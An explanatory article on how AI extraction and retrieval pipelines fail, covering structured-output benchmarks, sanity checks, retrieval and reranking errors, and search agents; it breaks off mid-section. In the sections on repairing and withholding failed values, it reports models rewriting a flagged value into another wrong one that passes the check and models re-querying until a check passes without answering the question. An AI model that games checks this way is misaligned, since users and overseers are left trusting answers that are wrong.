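Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, published in April, compared 21 models on filling schemas from three kinds of text. Their main measure is

value accuracy = (fields whose value exactly matches the ground truth) ÷ (all fields in the ground truth)

In one worked example, the correct record lists a film director's name, his nationality as "American", and his status as no longer alive. A model that writes "United States" for the nationality scores 2/3, although its record passes validation.

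| Source text | Test items | Best value accuracy | That model's valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% |
| OCR text from PDFs | 209 | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 99.5% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% |

On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of cases and got 82.5% of the values right. Near-perfect compliance was common only on these passages. On the transcripts, the share of valid outputs ranged from 54% to 99%, and an invalid output scored zero on all its values.

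All the models received text, including human transcripts of the meetings, so speech recognition errors can't explain the low score in the last row. The transcripts were about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages, and nearly all the schemas for the transcripts were complex.

The scoring method also accounts for some of the errors. Others are real, as when a model changed a product's target age from "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35". But "First of December" is marked wrong if the ground truth is "December 1st". List items must also be in the same order as in the ground truth, so a model that skips the first item shifts every later one and can lose credit for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on transcripts rises from 23.7% to 46.4% under a softer measure that gives credit for shared words.

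Singh and colleagues switched off reasoning, the intermediate steps some models write before answering, wherever the provider allowed it. Stronger models have appeared since April, so the scores don't show what the best systems can do now. The researchers' own model, Interfaze-Beta, ranks sixth overall among the 21.

### Large schemas and long documents

Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI tested larger schemas in February 2026, using 35 PDFs of company financial reports, credit agreements, research papers, CVs and sports results. Human annotators recorded 12,867 correct values. The researchers then used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to fill the schemas. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid JSON. No model produced a valid output for any of the seven financial reports, whose schema has 369 fields.

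Overall, the models passed 4.6% of the field checks, and the best one, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 6.9%. These rates are a poor measure of misreading because an invalid output fails every check and the financial reports supply 84% of the checks. Without the financial reports, the pass rate is 28.0%. Among valid outputs, it is 72.9%, though these probably came from the easier documents. A whole list can also count as a single field, so one wrong entry may fail the list even if the other values are right. This could explain why the sports results had 90% valid outputs but a pass rate of only 12.5%.

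The providers' enforced-schema modes lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. These modes support only part of JSON Schema, and all three providers rejected the schema for CVs. When Singh and colleagues enforced schemas for three models on the transcripts, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Neither result suggests that enforcing a schema makes the values much more accurate.

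Newer systems can fill very large records. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 systems on 100 artificial documents with an average of about 1,440 values each. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.1% on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy. But GPT-6 Astra extracted only 59 of the documents without error, and Claude Opus 5.5 only 61. The researchers had picked documents that most systems failed on in trial runs, so results on ordinary documents should be better. The researchers work at LlamaIndex, whose own extraction product came third, with 56 error-free documents.

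One misunderstanding can produce hundreds of wrong values. A test document contains an investment fund's list of holdings followed by three amendments. A note on page 2 explains that an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all earlier tables. The last amendment gives one holding as 164,865, while the original table has 181,170. A system that misses the note copies numbers from the right row and column of an outdated table, and gets 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong. Someone who counted errors by field would record 308 extraction faults, although correcting the one misunderstanding would fix them all.

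Tracing such an error is much easier if the system stores the page and position from which it took each value. A reviewer could then see that the Merrow's 25 came from the Still flying column. *ExtractBench Pro* required systems to return these positions, and GPT-6 Astra had the best score for getting both the value and its position right, at 72.2%. GPT-6 Astra and the other coding agents often left out the source for values they had calculated, because such values have no single place on the page.

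## Checks that catch impossible values

A sanity check is an automatic test that rejects or flags impossible or unlikely values. It doesn't need the ground truth, so a system can run it on every page, record and answer, including those no person reviews. But it misses wrong values that look reasonable.

### Kinds of check

A check can test a value by itself or compare it with something it should agree with. Each rule below could apply to a database of light aircraft.

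| Check | Rule | An error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The number built is a whole number | The heading "Built", copied as if it were a value |
| Range | The maximum weight is between 100 and 6,000 kg | 1.25 kg, from a page that writes 1,250 as 1.250 |
| Unit | The weight in kg times 2.205 equals the weight in pounds | 2,756 kg, copied from the pounds column |
| Agreement between fields | No more aircraft can be flying than the factory built | 25 built and 225 flying, from swapped columns |
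| Change over time | The number built never falls | 140, when last month's record had 225 |
| Agreement between sources | Two independent pages give the same number | 210, from an outdated page |

All five false answers about the Merrow 4 (210, 22525, 25, 140 and 250) would pass a check for whole numbers from 1 to 100,000. The sentence about the 225th and last aircraft contradicts all five, but a system can catch the errors this way only if it has that sentence and compares the answer with it. Comparing sources can also miss an error if two websites copied the same mistake.

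Statistical offices used such rules on survey forms long before AI systems did. In one primer in the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994), an age must lie between 0 and 120, a married person must be over 14, and the areas of a farm's fields must add up to its total area. A range can also depend on the group. For example, a "large farm" must have more than 500 acres. The primer also covers values that change too little. The number of hogs slaughtered may hardly vary from week to week, but their total weight should change, so an unchanged weight suggests that someone copied an old figure. A scraper that keeps returning an old copy of a page would produce the same pattern.

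Some of these rules catch impossible values, and others catch values that are only unusual. If a person died before being born, or a part is larger than the whole, the record certainly contains an error. But the age limit of 120 would reject the true age of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. A system can safely block impossible values but should only flag unusual ones.

Whether a value is impossible depends on how the quantity is defined. A vote share can't be 130%, but a growth rate can. Even a rule that parts must add up to the total needs some tolerance for rounding, since three equal shares rounded to 33% add up to 99%.

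### From census forms to machine learning

The best-known system of such rules comes from a 1976 paper by I. P. Fellegi of Statistics Canada and D. Holt of the University of Southampton, which the UN volume reprints. They wrote every rule as a combination of values that no record may contain, for example

{age under 15} ∩ {married} = failure

Because all rules have the same form, statisticians can add or remove one without rewriting the program. The computer can also work out corrections from the rules themselves. Fellegi and Holt's main principle is to change as few fields as possible.

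A record of a four-year-old who is married and has two children breaks two rules, one about age and marriage and one about age and children. Changing the age satisfies both, while keeping it would mean changing the other two fields, so the method changes the age. If the record had only age and marital status, changing either would be enough, and no one could tell from the rules which was wrong.

A Spanish simulation in the same UN volume shows the effect of such ties. The researchers planted random errors in survey records and had software correct them by this method. Fields linked to many others clearly improved. One field that depended on only one or two others did not improve, because software that makes the fewest possible changes can alter a correct field and leave the wrong one alone.

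Once the method has chosen a field, it can fill that field with a value from a similar record that passed the rules. This suits a census, which needs accurate totals and can tolerate errors in some individual records. But in a system that answers questions about a particular aircraft, using a number from a similar aircraft would mean inventing the answer.

Statistics Canada used the approach for its 1976 census, and *The application of a systematic method of automatic edit and imputation* (1978) evaluates that use. Forty years later, most automatic editing in official statistics was still based on it, according to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* (2016).

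Machine-learning engineers later adopted similar checks for training data and for the data their models receive in use. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues pointed out in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that errors in this data can cancel the benefit of a better algorithm. Google's pipelines checked petabytes of data every day, according to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. Google also released its tool, TensorFlow Data Validation, which flags missing fields, out-of-range values and wrong types.

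Writing rules by hand is slow, so some tools propose them. Amazon's Deequ derives rules from profiles of past data, as *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* explains. These rules describe what has been usual, so a change in the world can set them off as easily as a mistake. False alarms have been a persistent problem. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that was tested at one large technology company, where the share of alarms that pointed to real problems was 2.1 times as high as with an earlier method.

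### What a range check can catch

The chance that a range check catches an error depends on the size of the error and the width of the range. Suppose the true values of a field span *d* decades, or factors of ten, and the check allows exactly that span. Suppose also that the values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. A misplaced decimal point that multiplies a value by ten moves it up by one decade. The result leaves the range only if the true value was already in the top decade, so

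P(caught) = 1/*d*, for *d* ≥ 1

A range check always catches a decimal point moved by one place if the top of the range is at most ten times the bottom. Even a wide range for adult height, from 0.5 to 2.8 metres, meets this condition, so the check catches a height of 1.75 metres that becomes 17.5. Company revenues from $10,000 to $10 billion span six factors of ten, so the check catches only one such error in six.

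By the same reasoning, the chance of catching an error that multiplies the value by *f* is log₁₀(*f*)/*d*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Error | Factor | Caught if values span one decade | Caught if they span six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 becomes 1,350 | 1.08 | 3% | 0.6% |
| Pounds recorded as kilograms | 2.2 | 34% | 6% |
| Decimal point one place too far right | 10 | 100% | 17% |
| Amount in thousands multiplied by 1,000 twice | 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

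A parser benchmark can heavily penalize a change from 1,250 to 1,350 because it compares the output with the correct text, but a range check will nearly always miss it. When the range is wide, a check usually catches fewer errors in real data than the formula predicts, because values tend to cluster in the middle and developers leave some room at both ends. Narrower limits for each group improve the odds of catching an error. If a company is known to be small, and the revenues of small companies span a factor of 100, the check will catch half of the tenfold errors.

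Many real errors are too small to produce an impossible value. *PaperAnchor* (2026) examined numbers that AI writing agents computed and added to their texts, and found that about 4% were wrong. In one case, an agent reported a result as 48 percentage points when it was 48 episodes out of 200, or 24 points. Both are possible percentages, so a check for impossible values would miss the error. Recomputing the numbers from the data caught 14 of 16 errors in a sample that people had also checked.

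Hardware errors can look just as ordinary. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) analysed 600 million values corrupted by faults in graphics chips. Only about 1% had become infinite or "not a number", which a program can reject without knowing what the data means.

Suppose a system extracts 1,000 values and gets 50 wrong. Of the 50 wrong values, 20 fall outside the allowed range. About five of the 950 correct values (0.5%) also fall outside it.

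| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 945 | 975 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four out of five alarms are justified, so the check looks good to people who review the alarms, but it finds only 40% of the errors. About 3% of the values that pass are still wrong, compared with 5% of all values before the check.

The alarms also become less reliable as the extraction improves. With five wrong values in 1,000, the same check would find two of them and still flag about five correct ones, so most alarms would be false. A team may think the check has broken, even though its error rates haven't changed.

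### Finding the stage where a value went wrong

Running the same check after every stage can also help locate a fault. Suppose another table on the Merrow page lists 40 aircraft produced in the 1960s, 120 in the 1970s and 65 in the 1980s, for a total of 225. A user asks for all four figures, and the system checks after parsing, after extraction and again after generation whether the three decade figures add up to the total.

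| What went wrong | After parsing | After extraction | After generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser turned 120 into 12 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The extraction step recorded 56 instead of 65 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The generator wrote 102 instead of 120 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The first check to fail suggests that the stage just before it introduced the fault. A check that ran only on the final answer would fail in all three cases without showing the cause. The system should also test the original page, because if the maker's figures don't add up, the check will fail after parsing even though the parser copied them correctly.

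This method can point to the wrong stage, because a check catches only errors that break its rule. Suppose the parser keeps all four numbers but loses their headings. Three of the numbers still add up to the fourth, so the output passes. If the extraction step then records 120 as the total, the check first fails after extraction, although the parser lost the headings that extraction needed. A retrieval error can pass the checks at every stage, because the table on the wrong page, such as the Merrow 5's, may also add up.

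*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports a fault that became visible one step late. An AI system had to average an index of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no header row, so the program that read them used the first row of data as column names and then merged the files without raising an error.

A check on a sample of 100 rows found that the merge had made the table 260 times as long, when the limit was five times. Another found that the share of empty cells in the column used for matching rows had risen by 45 percentage points. The system labelled the problem a merge error, but its repair included detecting that the files had no column names and adding them, so the first fault was in reading the files. A check right after the files were read, such as one that column names are not numbers, could have located that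 fault.

### Asking the model to try again

A failed check can also trigger a correction. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (Fang, Lü and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when reading research papers to collect laser designs in a database. These lasers consist of many semiconductor layers, each a few nanometres thick, and their properties depend on the thickness and material of every layer.

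The models sometimes misplaced a decimal point. In one case, layer widths of 3.8 and 13.0 nanometres became 0.38 and 1.3, probably because the model confused nanometres with ångströms, which are a tenth the size. The system therefore checks that each value falls within a numeric range and that related lists, such as materials and widths, have the same length. If a check fails, it sends the field back to the model with an explanation of the expected unit, range or rule.

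Fang and colleagues tested 12 models on 42 papers using the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system found. The average score rose from 64.7% with an ordinary prompt to 70.4% with the full system. The scores listed for individual models average 63.0% and 69.5%, a slightly larger gain. Ten models improved, including GLM-4.6, which gained 24.1 points, but GPT-5-chat lost 9.8 points.

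These results don't show how much the checks contributed. The full system also had a detailed schema with instructions for each field and a different output format, and the researchers never tested it with only the re-extraction switched off.

The published ranges would not have caught their own example, because the schema allows layer widths from 0 to 30 nanometres and both 0.38 and 1.3 fall within that range. A lower limit of zero cannot catch a positive number that is too small. The range would catch the opposite mistake of copying 38 ångströms as 38 nanometres. If a paper gives the total thickness of the layers, comparing it with the sum of their widths would catch an error in either direction, unless the model had made the same error in the total.

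*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It tests a method that checks steps in a model's reasoning and interrupts the model as soon as one fails. The researchers ran each problem five times with the checks and five times without. With the checks, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and answers used 6–7% more tokens. The experiment shows that immediate correction can help, though the gain could be different for values copied from documents. The method works only when the model writes the faulty step in a form the checker can evaluate.

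### What to do with a value that fails

Discarding every value that fails is simple, but it removes true outliers along with the errors. In the example of 1,000 values, the check flagged the five most extreme correct values. If a user asks which company had the highest revenue, the answer may be among them. Fellegi and Holt also warned that dropping failed records assumes they resemble those that passed.

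A model asked to repair the value may return another wrong value that passes the check. Suppose the extraction step returns 22525 for the Merrow 4, and the system tells the model that the number must be below 10,000. The model could return 2252, which passes and is more believable than the original error. Once the model knows the rule, passing the check is weaker evidence that the value is right. The trace should keep the original value and the check it failed, or nobody will be able to attribute the error later.

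*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compares several responses to a failed check when AI agents query online databases. These databases sometimes ignore part of a request without reporting an error. Eleven of the 15 public research databases tested did this in at least one way.

The main check requires two parts to add up to a whole. Suppose a database holds 40 liver samples, and an agent queries it for the number that came from women. If the database doesn't apply the filter for sex, it returns 40. The checking program then queries it for the number of liver samples that did not come from women, and the database again returns 40. The two counts should add up to 40 but come to 80, so at least one must be wrong.

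The researchers planted such faults in test databases and measured how often seven open models gave a wrong count.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The model receives a warning | 70.1% |
| The model receives a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The program withholds the count and accepts only checked ones | 1.7% |

The warning alone changed little, although the models often mentioned it in their answers. They apparently treated giving a number as part of the task. Permission to abstain helped much more, but between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, gave 89.4% wrong answers without a check, 11.3% with a warning and none when the program withheld the count.

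Withholding mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. Under these faults, the share of tasks answered correctly fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, while accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%. If a quarter of tasks had faults, the protected system would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without protection, it would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. Which is better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

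In another version, the program accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed one visible. Some models then kept sending different queries until one passed, even if it didn't answer the question. Of the open models' answers, 8.8% were wrong, and about half of these came from such repeated queries.

Dip and colleagues also tried a program that repaired failed counts by calculating them another way. It worked well on the faults it was designed for. On 216 tasks with six new kinds of fault, it returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. Withholding failed counts instead gave 41 correct and 53 wrong counts, and all 53 came from faults that the check could not detect. Repair would have given a user more correct answers but no way to recognize the wrong ones.

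The system withholds a result that is impossible because it breaks a rule of arithmetic, but normally only gives a warning when a result is unusual because it breaks a rule learned from past data. If a learned rule held in *n* correct examples, the system estimates the rule's false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2) and withholds results that break it only if that rate is at most 1%. This requires at least 98 correct examples, and none of the learned rules in the study had that many.

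### Whether models notice by themselves

Separate checks would matter less if models reliably questioned strange values. In October, *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten recent models would do this without being told to look for errors. The test used records of real e-commerce tasks and replaced one intermediate result with a wrong but plausible one, such as a related product category or a neighbouring range of numbers. The models could get the correct value by repeating the earlier request.

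When a tool returned a wrong value, models noticed the problem and tried to address it in only 21% to 34% of cases. Their success rate fell from 72–83% with the correct value to 28–40% with the wrong one. When the tool openly reported a failure instead, they succeeded in 51–56% of cases, so the lack of a visible error accounted for much of the loss. Models noticed wrong numbers more often than wrong categories. An extra instruction to question every result made three models notice more errors, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks with it.

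Those values were plausible, and impossible ones should be easier to notice. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put both kinds into tables in *RADAR*, including a resting heart rate of 220 and events that ended before they started. Using code, o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables. It scored 83.3% when a table contained extreme values and 41.1% when fields contradicted each other. The prompt told the models to watch for such faults, so these results don't show what the models would notice unprompted. The models are also old now.

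In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) added impossible measurements to medical questions without warning the models, and these often misled the models. However, an AI attacker chose the changes to cause mistakes, so the experiment doesn't measure how models handle accidental errors.

Asking a model to check for errors usually helps, though often not enough. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewed scientific manuscripts containing 145 known errors. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review request and 22.2% when the prompt asked them to verify the content. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes a similar result from 2024, in which models often accepted the output of a deliberately broken calculator, but a short warning helped them detect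 its errors.

One possible reason is that models judge what is typical better than what is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that, in one test, every model gave an impossible sentence a higher probability than a merely unlikely one at least half the time. The study measured sentence probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering may do better. None of these experiments gave current models ordinary documents containing impossible figures without a warning. Until someone tests this, a rule such as "the end must come after the start" is safer in code, where it runs every time.

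## How the right passage fails to reach the model

A sanity check can test only what the system has found. Chunking, retrieval and reranking each determine which text reaches the next stage, and any of them can lose the passage that contains the answer.

### Chunking

Most systems cut the parsed text into chunks after a fixed number of tokens or at paragraph breaks. This typically goes wrong when a cut separates a sentence from the words that explain it.

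Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The corpus contained a chunk explaining that "the country" faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but the sentence that named the Philippines was in another chunk. The retriever gave the chunk with the answer a low score and returned the one with the name, which attributed the risk to the country's location only in general terms, and the generator's answer was just as vague.

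A badly cut chunk can also reach the generator without the information needed to answer the question. In another of their cases, the cut removed a sentence about a travel company's new online booking platform. The retrieved chunk mentioned only "this user-friendly platform", and the generator replied that the type of platform was not specified.

Larger chunks break fewer of these links, but they mix topics, which makes each chunk harder to match with a question. *Late chunking* avoids this trade-off. A model reads the whole document and computes an embedding for every token before the system groups these embeddings into chunks. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of an article on Berlin, where a chunk that begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants" stays connected to the city's name. But the generator still receives the original words and may have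 to guess which city they describe.

Anthropic's *contextual retrieval* adds a short explanation to the text of each chunk before indexing it. In Anthropic's tests, which *CRAwLeR* (2026) summarizes, this reduced failures to find the right chunk in the top 20 by 35%. Adding a keyword index increased the reduction to 49%, and adding a reranker as well increased it to 67%.

### Retrieval

Most retrievers score the stored chunks against the question with keyword search, embeddings or both, and return the highest-scoring ones.

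BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, gives a chunk a higher score for each word it shares with the question, especially if the word is rare in the corpus. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long chunks lose points because they match more words by chance.

Embedding search compares the question's list of numbers, *q*, with the chunk's, *c*:

similarity = (*q* · *c*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*c*|)

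The numerator multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds the products. The denominator divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions count. The result is near 1 if the embedding model treats the texts as close in meaning, so "typhoon" can match "tropical storm" even though they share no words.

Embeddings are weaker on rare names and exact figures. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reviews research showing that embedding retrievers do far worse than BM25 on simple questions about particular people, places and things, and work mainly for names that were common in their training data. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested questions whose answer is one printed figure in a named row and column. A system with embedding search got 12.5% of them right, against 70.8% for one that reads documents through explicit operations. Such documents contain thousands of nearly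 identical numbers, which makes the right one hard to find, and flattening the tables during parsing makes it harder.

Retrieval can fail on a question about two things even if each would be easy to find alone. Leung and colleagues asked about the financing of Vanguard Media Group in 2019 and Energex Corp. in 2021. The top-ranked chunks all concerned one company, and the answer left out Energex.

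A question about two companies can retrieve chunks about only one of them, because the retriever scores each chunk separately and has no rule that both companies must appear. Suppose six chunks about Vanguard score between 0.72 and 0.80, and the best one about Energex scores 0.70. A system that keeps the top five chunks will then have nothing on Energex. Searching for each company separately would solve the problem.

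Two-step questions are harder to split into separate searches, because the first passage reveals what to search for next. For example, a question about where a film's director was born might name only the film. In *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026), the first passage needed for such questions typically ranked high, but the second sometimes ranked 49th, 65th or 90th.

### Reranking

A reranker usually scores relevance more accurately than the retriever because it processes the question and passage together. This is too slow for a whole corpus, so the reranker scores only the retriever's candidates and passes the best ones to the model.

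A reranker's typical fault is to drop a passage that the retriever had found. Leung and colleagues asked which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer sentence. The retriever found the chunk containing Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker scored it below the threshold. The generator's output stated that Price's sentence was missing but still named Torres, who had received four years.

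Reranking helps more often than it hurts. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that searched with BM25 and received five passages at a time. The agent answered 57.2% of questions correctly without a reranker, 63.1% when a reranker chose the five passages from the top 10 candidates, and 68.9% when it chose them from the top 50.

A reranker can't recover a passage that is missing from its list of candidates. *Association Is Not Similarity* examined 50 questions on which both its reranking method and ordinary embedding search had failed. In about 40% of them, at least one necessary passage was not in the top 100.

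### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a search has worked:

recall at *k* = (relevant passages among the first *k*) ÷ (all relevant passages in the corpus)

precision at *k* = (relevant passages among the first *k*) ÷ *k*

Suppose four passages in a corpus state how many Merrow 4s the factory built. The retriever returns ten passages, including three of those four, ranked first, fourth and eighth. It misses the other one.

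| Passages kept (*k*) | Relevant | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 = 25% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 10 | 3 | 3/4 = 75% | 3/10 = 30% |

Keeping more passages never lowers recall, but it often lowers precision. Neither metric shows whether the generator had enough information to answer. Here a recall of 25% is enough, because each of the four passages gives the number. For the question about Vanguard and Energex, a recall of 50% could mean that everything about one company is missing.

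### When the labels are wrong

To compute recall, someone has to label the relevant passages. Nobody can read a whole corpus for every question, so the labels usually cover only passages that an earlier search found. If a better retriever finds the answer in an unlabeled passage, recall doesn't count it.

In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) ran four retrievers on 858 questions from conversations and kept five documents for each question. When none of the five had been labelled relevant, they had a language model judge whether the documents nevertheless supported the correct answer. The model judged that they did in 28% of these cases with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest.

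One question was why glucose meters don't detect other sugars. The retriever found a document explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with glucose. The dataset labelled this document irrelevant, although the document it labelled relevant contained the same passage word for word. According to these labels, retrieval failed and the best response was to abstain, even if the model could answer correctly from the document it received.

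The share of false misses rises partly because a strong retriever leaves few real misses, so labelling errors make up more of what remains. The judge was a language model and may have been too lenient. But when it had found the answer in the documents, a small generator answered 62% to 67% of the supposed misses correctly, compared with only 23% to 30% when it had not. On a second dataset, with human labels, the share of false misses rose from 23% with the weakest retriever to about 40% with the strongest. Teams that rely on labels will therefore blame retrieval too often, and the error grows as their retriever improves.

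Some relevance labels point to a wrong answer. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the year in which the world's leading ice hockey league was established. One passage labelled relevant is about the Minnesota Wild, a team founded in 1997, while an unlabelled passage gives the correct year, 1917. A retriever that found only the passage about the team would score better than one that found only the passage with the right answer.

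Labels can also go out of date. If someone labelled the Merrow page that gives 210 as the right source before production ended, a retriever that later returned that page would still score full recall, while one that returned only a newer page giving 225 would score zero. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of change in the documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of supporting documents that came from LangChain's main repository fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. Yet all but one of 203 questions remained fully answerable, because other projects' documentation covered the same facts. The old labels would have missed many of these new sources. After relabelling, the retrievers ranked in almost the same order as before on recall at 50, so the remedy is to update the labels and keep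 the questions.

### Why more passages can make answers worse

Sending the generator more passages when the right ones keep going missing can backfire. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) shows why, using 500 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and a corpus of 20,958 paragraphs. A small embedding model, MiniLM, retrieves the chunks, and an older generator, FLAN-T5-base, writes the answers.

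Muthyam separates three kinds of failure. In a retrieval failure, no retrieved chunk comes from the right paragraph. In a packing failure, the answer is missing from the final prompt, which has room for about 452 tokens of retrieved text. In a generation failure, the answer is in the prompt but the model's reply is wrong. Cutting the text into 80-token chunks and deleting very short ones made 23 of the 500 questions unanswerable before retrieval began, compared with 3 for 140-token chunks.

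The table gives averages over four chunk sizes, with and without reranking. F1 here measures word overlap between the reply and the correct answer.

| Chunks retrieved | Right paragraph found | Answer in the prompt | Exactly correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 0.426 |

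Retrieving five chunks instead of three reduced retrieval failures from 22.2% to 16.6% of questions. But the share of questions that the model got wrong even though the answer was in its prompt rose from at least 26.8% to at least 42.9%. A team that looked only at the five-chunk results would blame the generator, although the change in retrieval settings made the answers worse.

Truncation may be a simpler explanation than Muthyam's suggestion that extra passages distract the model. FLAN-T5 received at most 512 tokens, and the average input reached 470 with five chunks, so some prompts were probably cut short. The question came after the passages, so a cut at the end could have removed it. The results for individual settings also look more like truncation than distraction. With five chunks of 120 tokens, only 19.6% of replies were exactly correct, compared with 45.4% for five chunks of 140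 tokens, though the answer was in the prompt about equally often.

Distraction does occur in other small models. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) gave Phi-2 the right passage alone and then with 19 similar but wrong ones, and the model's exact-match score fell from 52.5 to 24.5. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less related passages of similar length raised the score to 30.5, so similar wording explains part of the loss, but most of it remained. *RAGalyst* (2025), which used a 4-billion-parameter generator, found that answers were typically best with three to five chunks. None of these results shows how many chunks work best for a current large model.

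### Bad queries and bad search engines

Many newer systems let an agent write its own searches, read the results and search again. In these systems, evidence can be missing because the agent searched for the wrong thing or because the search engine failed to return it for a good query.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents that used the same search engine to answer 830 difficult questions from a corpus of about 100,000 documents. On average, the weakest agent found 52.0% of the documents labelled as containing the answer, and the best found 78.7%. More searching did not explain the difference, since the weakest agent typically made 33 searches per question and the best made 14.

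In one case, the question described a US state, and one clue mentioned its border with a region of a neighbouring country. An agent took the clue to mean that the place could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and reported a Himalayan bird instead of Idaho's mountain bluebird. A better search engine would only have found more about Uttarakhand. The agent needed to drop its first guess. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found that effective agents try a substantially different query after a failed search.

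Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that evidence is missing because of the queries, not the search engine. Their experiment shows this only for the differences between agents, because it used the same engine throughout. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had already compared engines on the same questions and documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with an embedding-based engine.

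Even that comparison depends on BM25's settings. Chen and colleagues used the defaults, which penalize long documents too little. When Meng and colleagues gave a smaller agent BM25 with these defaults, it answered 25.9% of the questions correctly. With settings meant for long documents, it answered 44.3% correctly, slightly more than the 42.1% it achieved with the embedding engine.

How well a query works also depends on the search engine. Meng and colleagues found that agents write strings of keywords with quotation marks, such as "90+7" followed by "attendance" and a number. These queries suit BM25, which searches for the query's own words, but not retrievers trained on full questions. Rewriting the queries as questions significantly improved these retrievers' results.

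Two reruns can help separate the causes, one with the agent's query on another engine and one with a better query on the original engine.

| Same query, other engine | Better query, same engine | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the passage | Misses it | The engine or its settings |
| Misses it | Finds it | The query |
| Finds it | Finds it | The query doesn't suit the engine |
| Misses it | Misses it | Both, or the passage isn't in the index |

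The better query must use only what the agent could have known at that point, because anyone who has seen the answer can write a query that finds it.

Estimates of how often agents fail because evidence is missing vary widely. For five of the six agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested, 52% to 64% of errors occurred in runs that never retrieved a document labelled as containing the answer. Some documents may contain the answer without being labelled, which could inflate these figures. The effect is probably small, because on questions where only some agents retrieved a labelled document, the others answered correctly only 2.2% of the time.

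*SearchAuditor*, which looks for the message where a run went wrong, attributes only 22.8% of failures to evidence that the agent never retrieved. It studied different runs, and its method could count a failure to find the document as a reasoning error if a reasoning mistake came earlier. In a quarter of all the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent retrieved.

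## How the model goes wrong with the right passage in front of it

A model can misread, ignore or overstate the passages it receives. The first step in telling these generation faults from retrieval faults is to check whether the passages contained enough information to answer the question.

### What counts as sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this check. A context, meaning all the passages the model receives, is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. To be plausible, an answer need only be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The check doesn't need the correct answer, so a system can run it on questions from real users.

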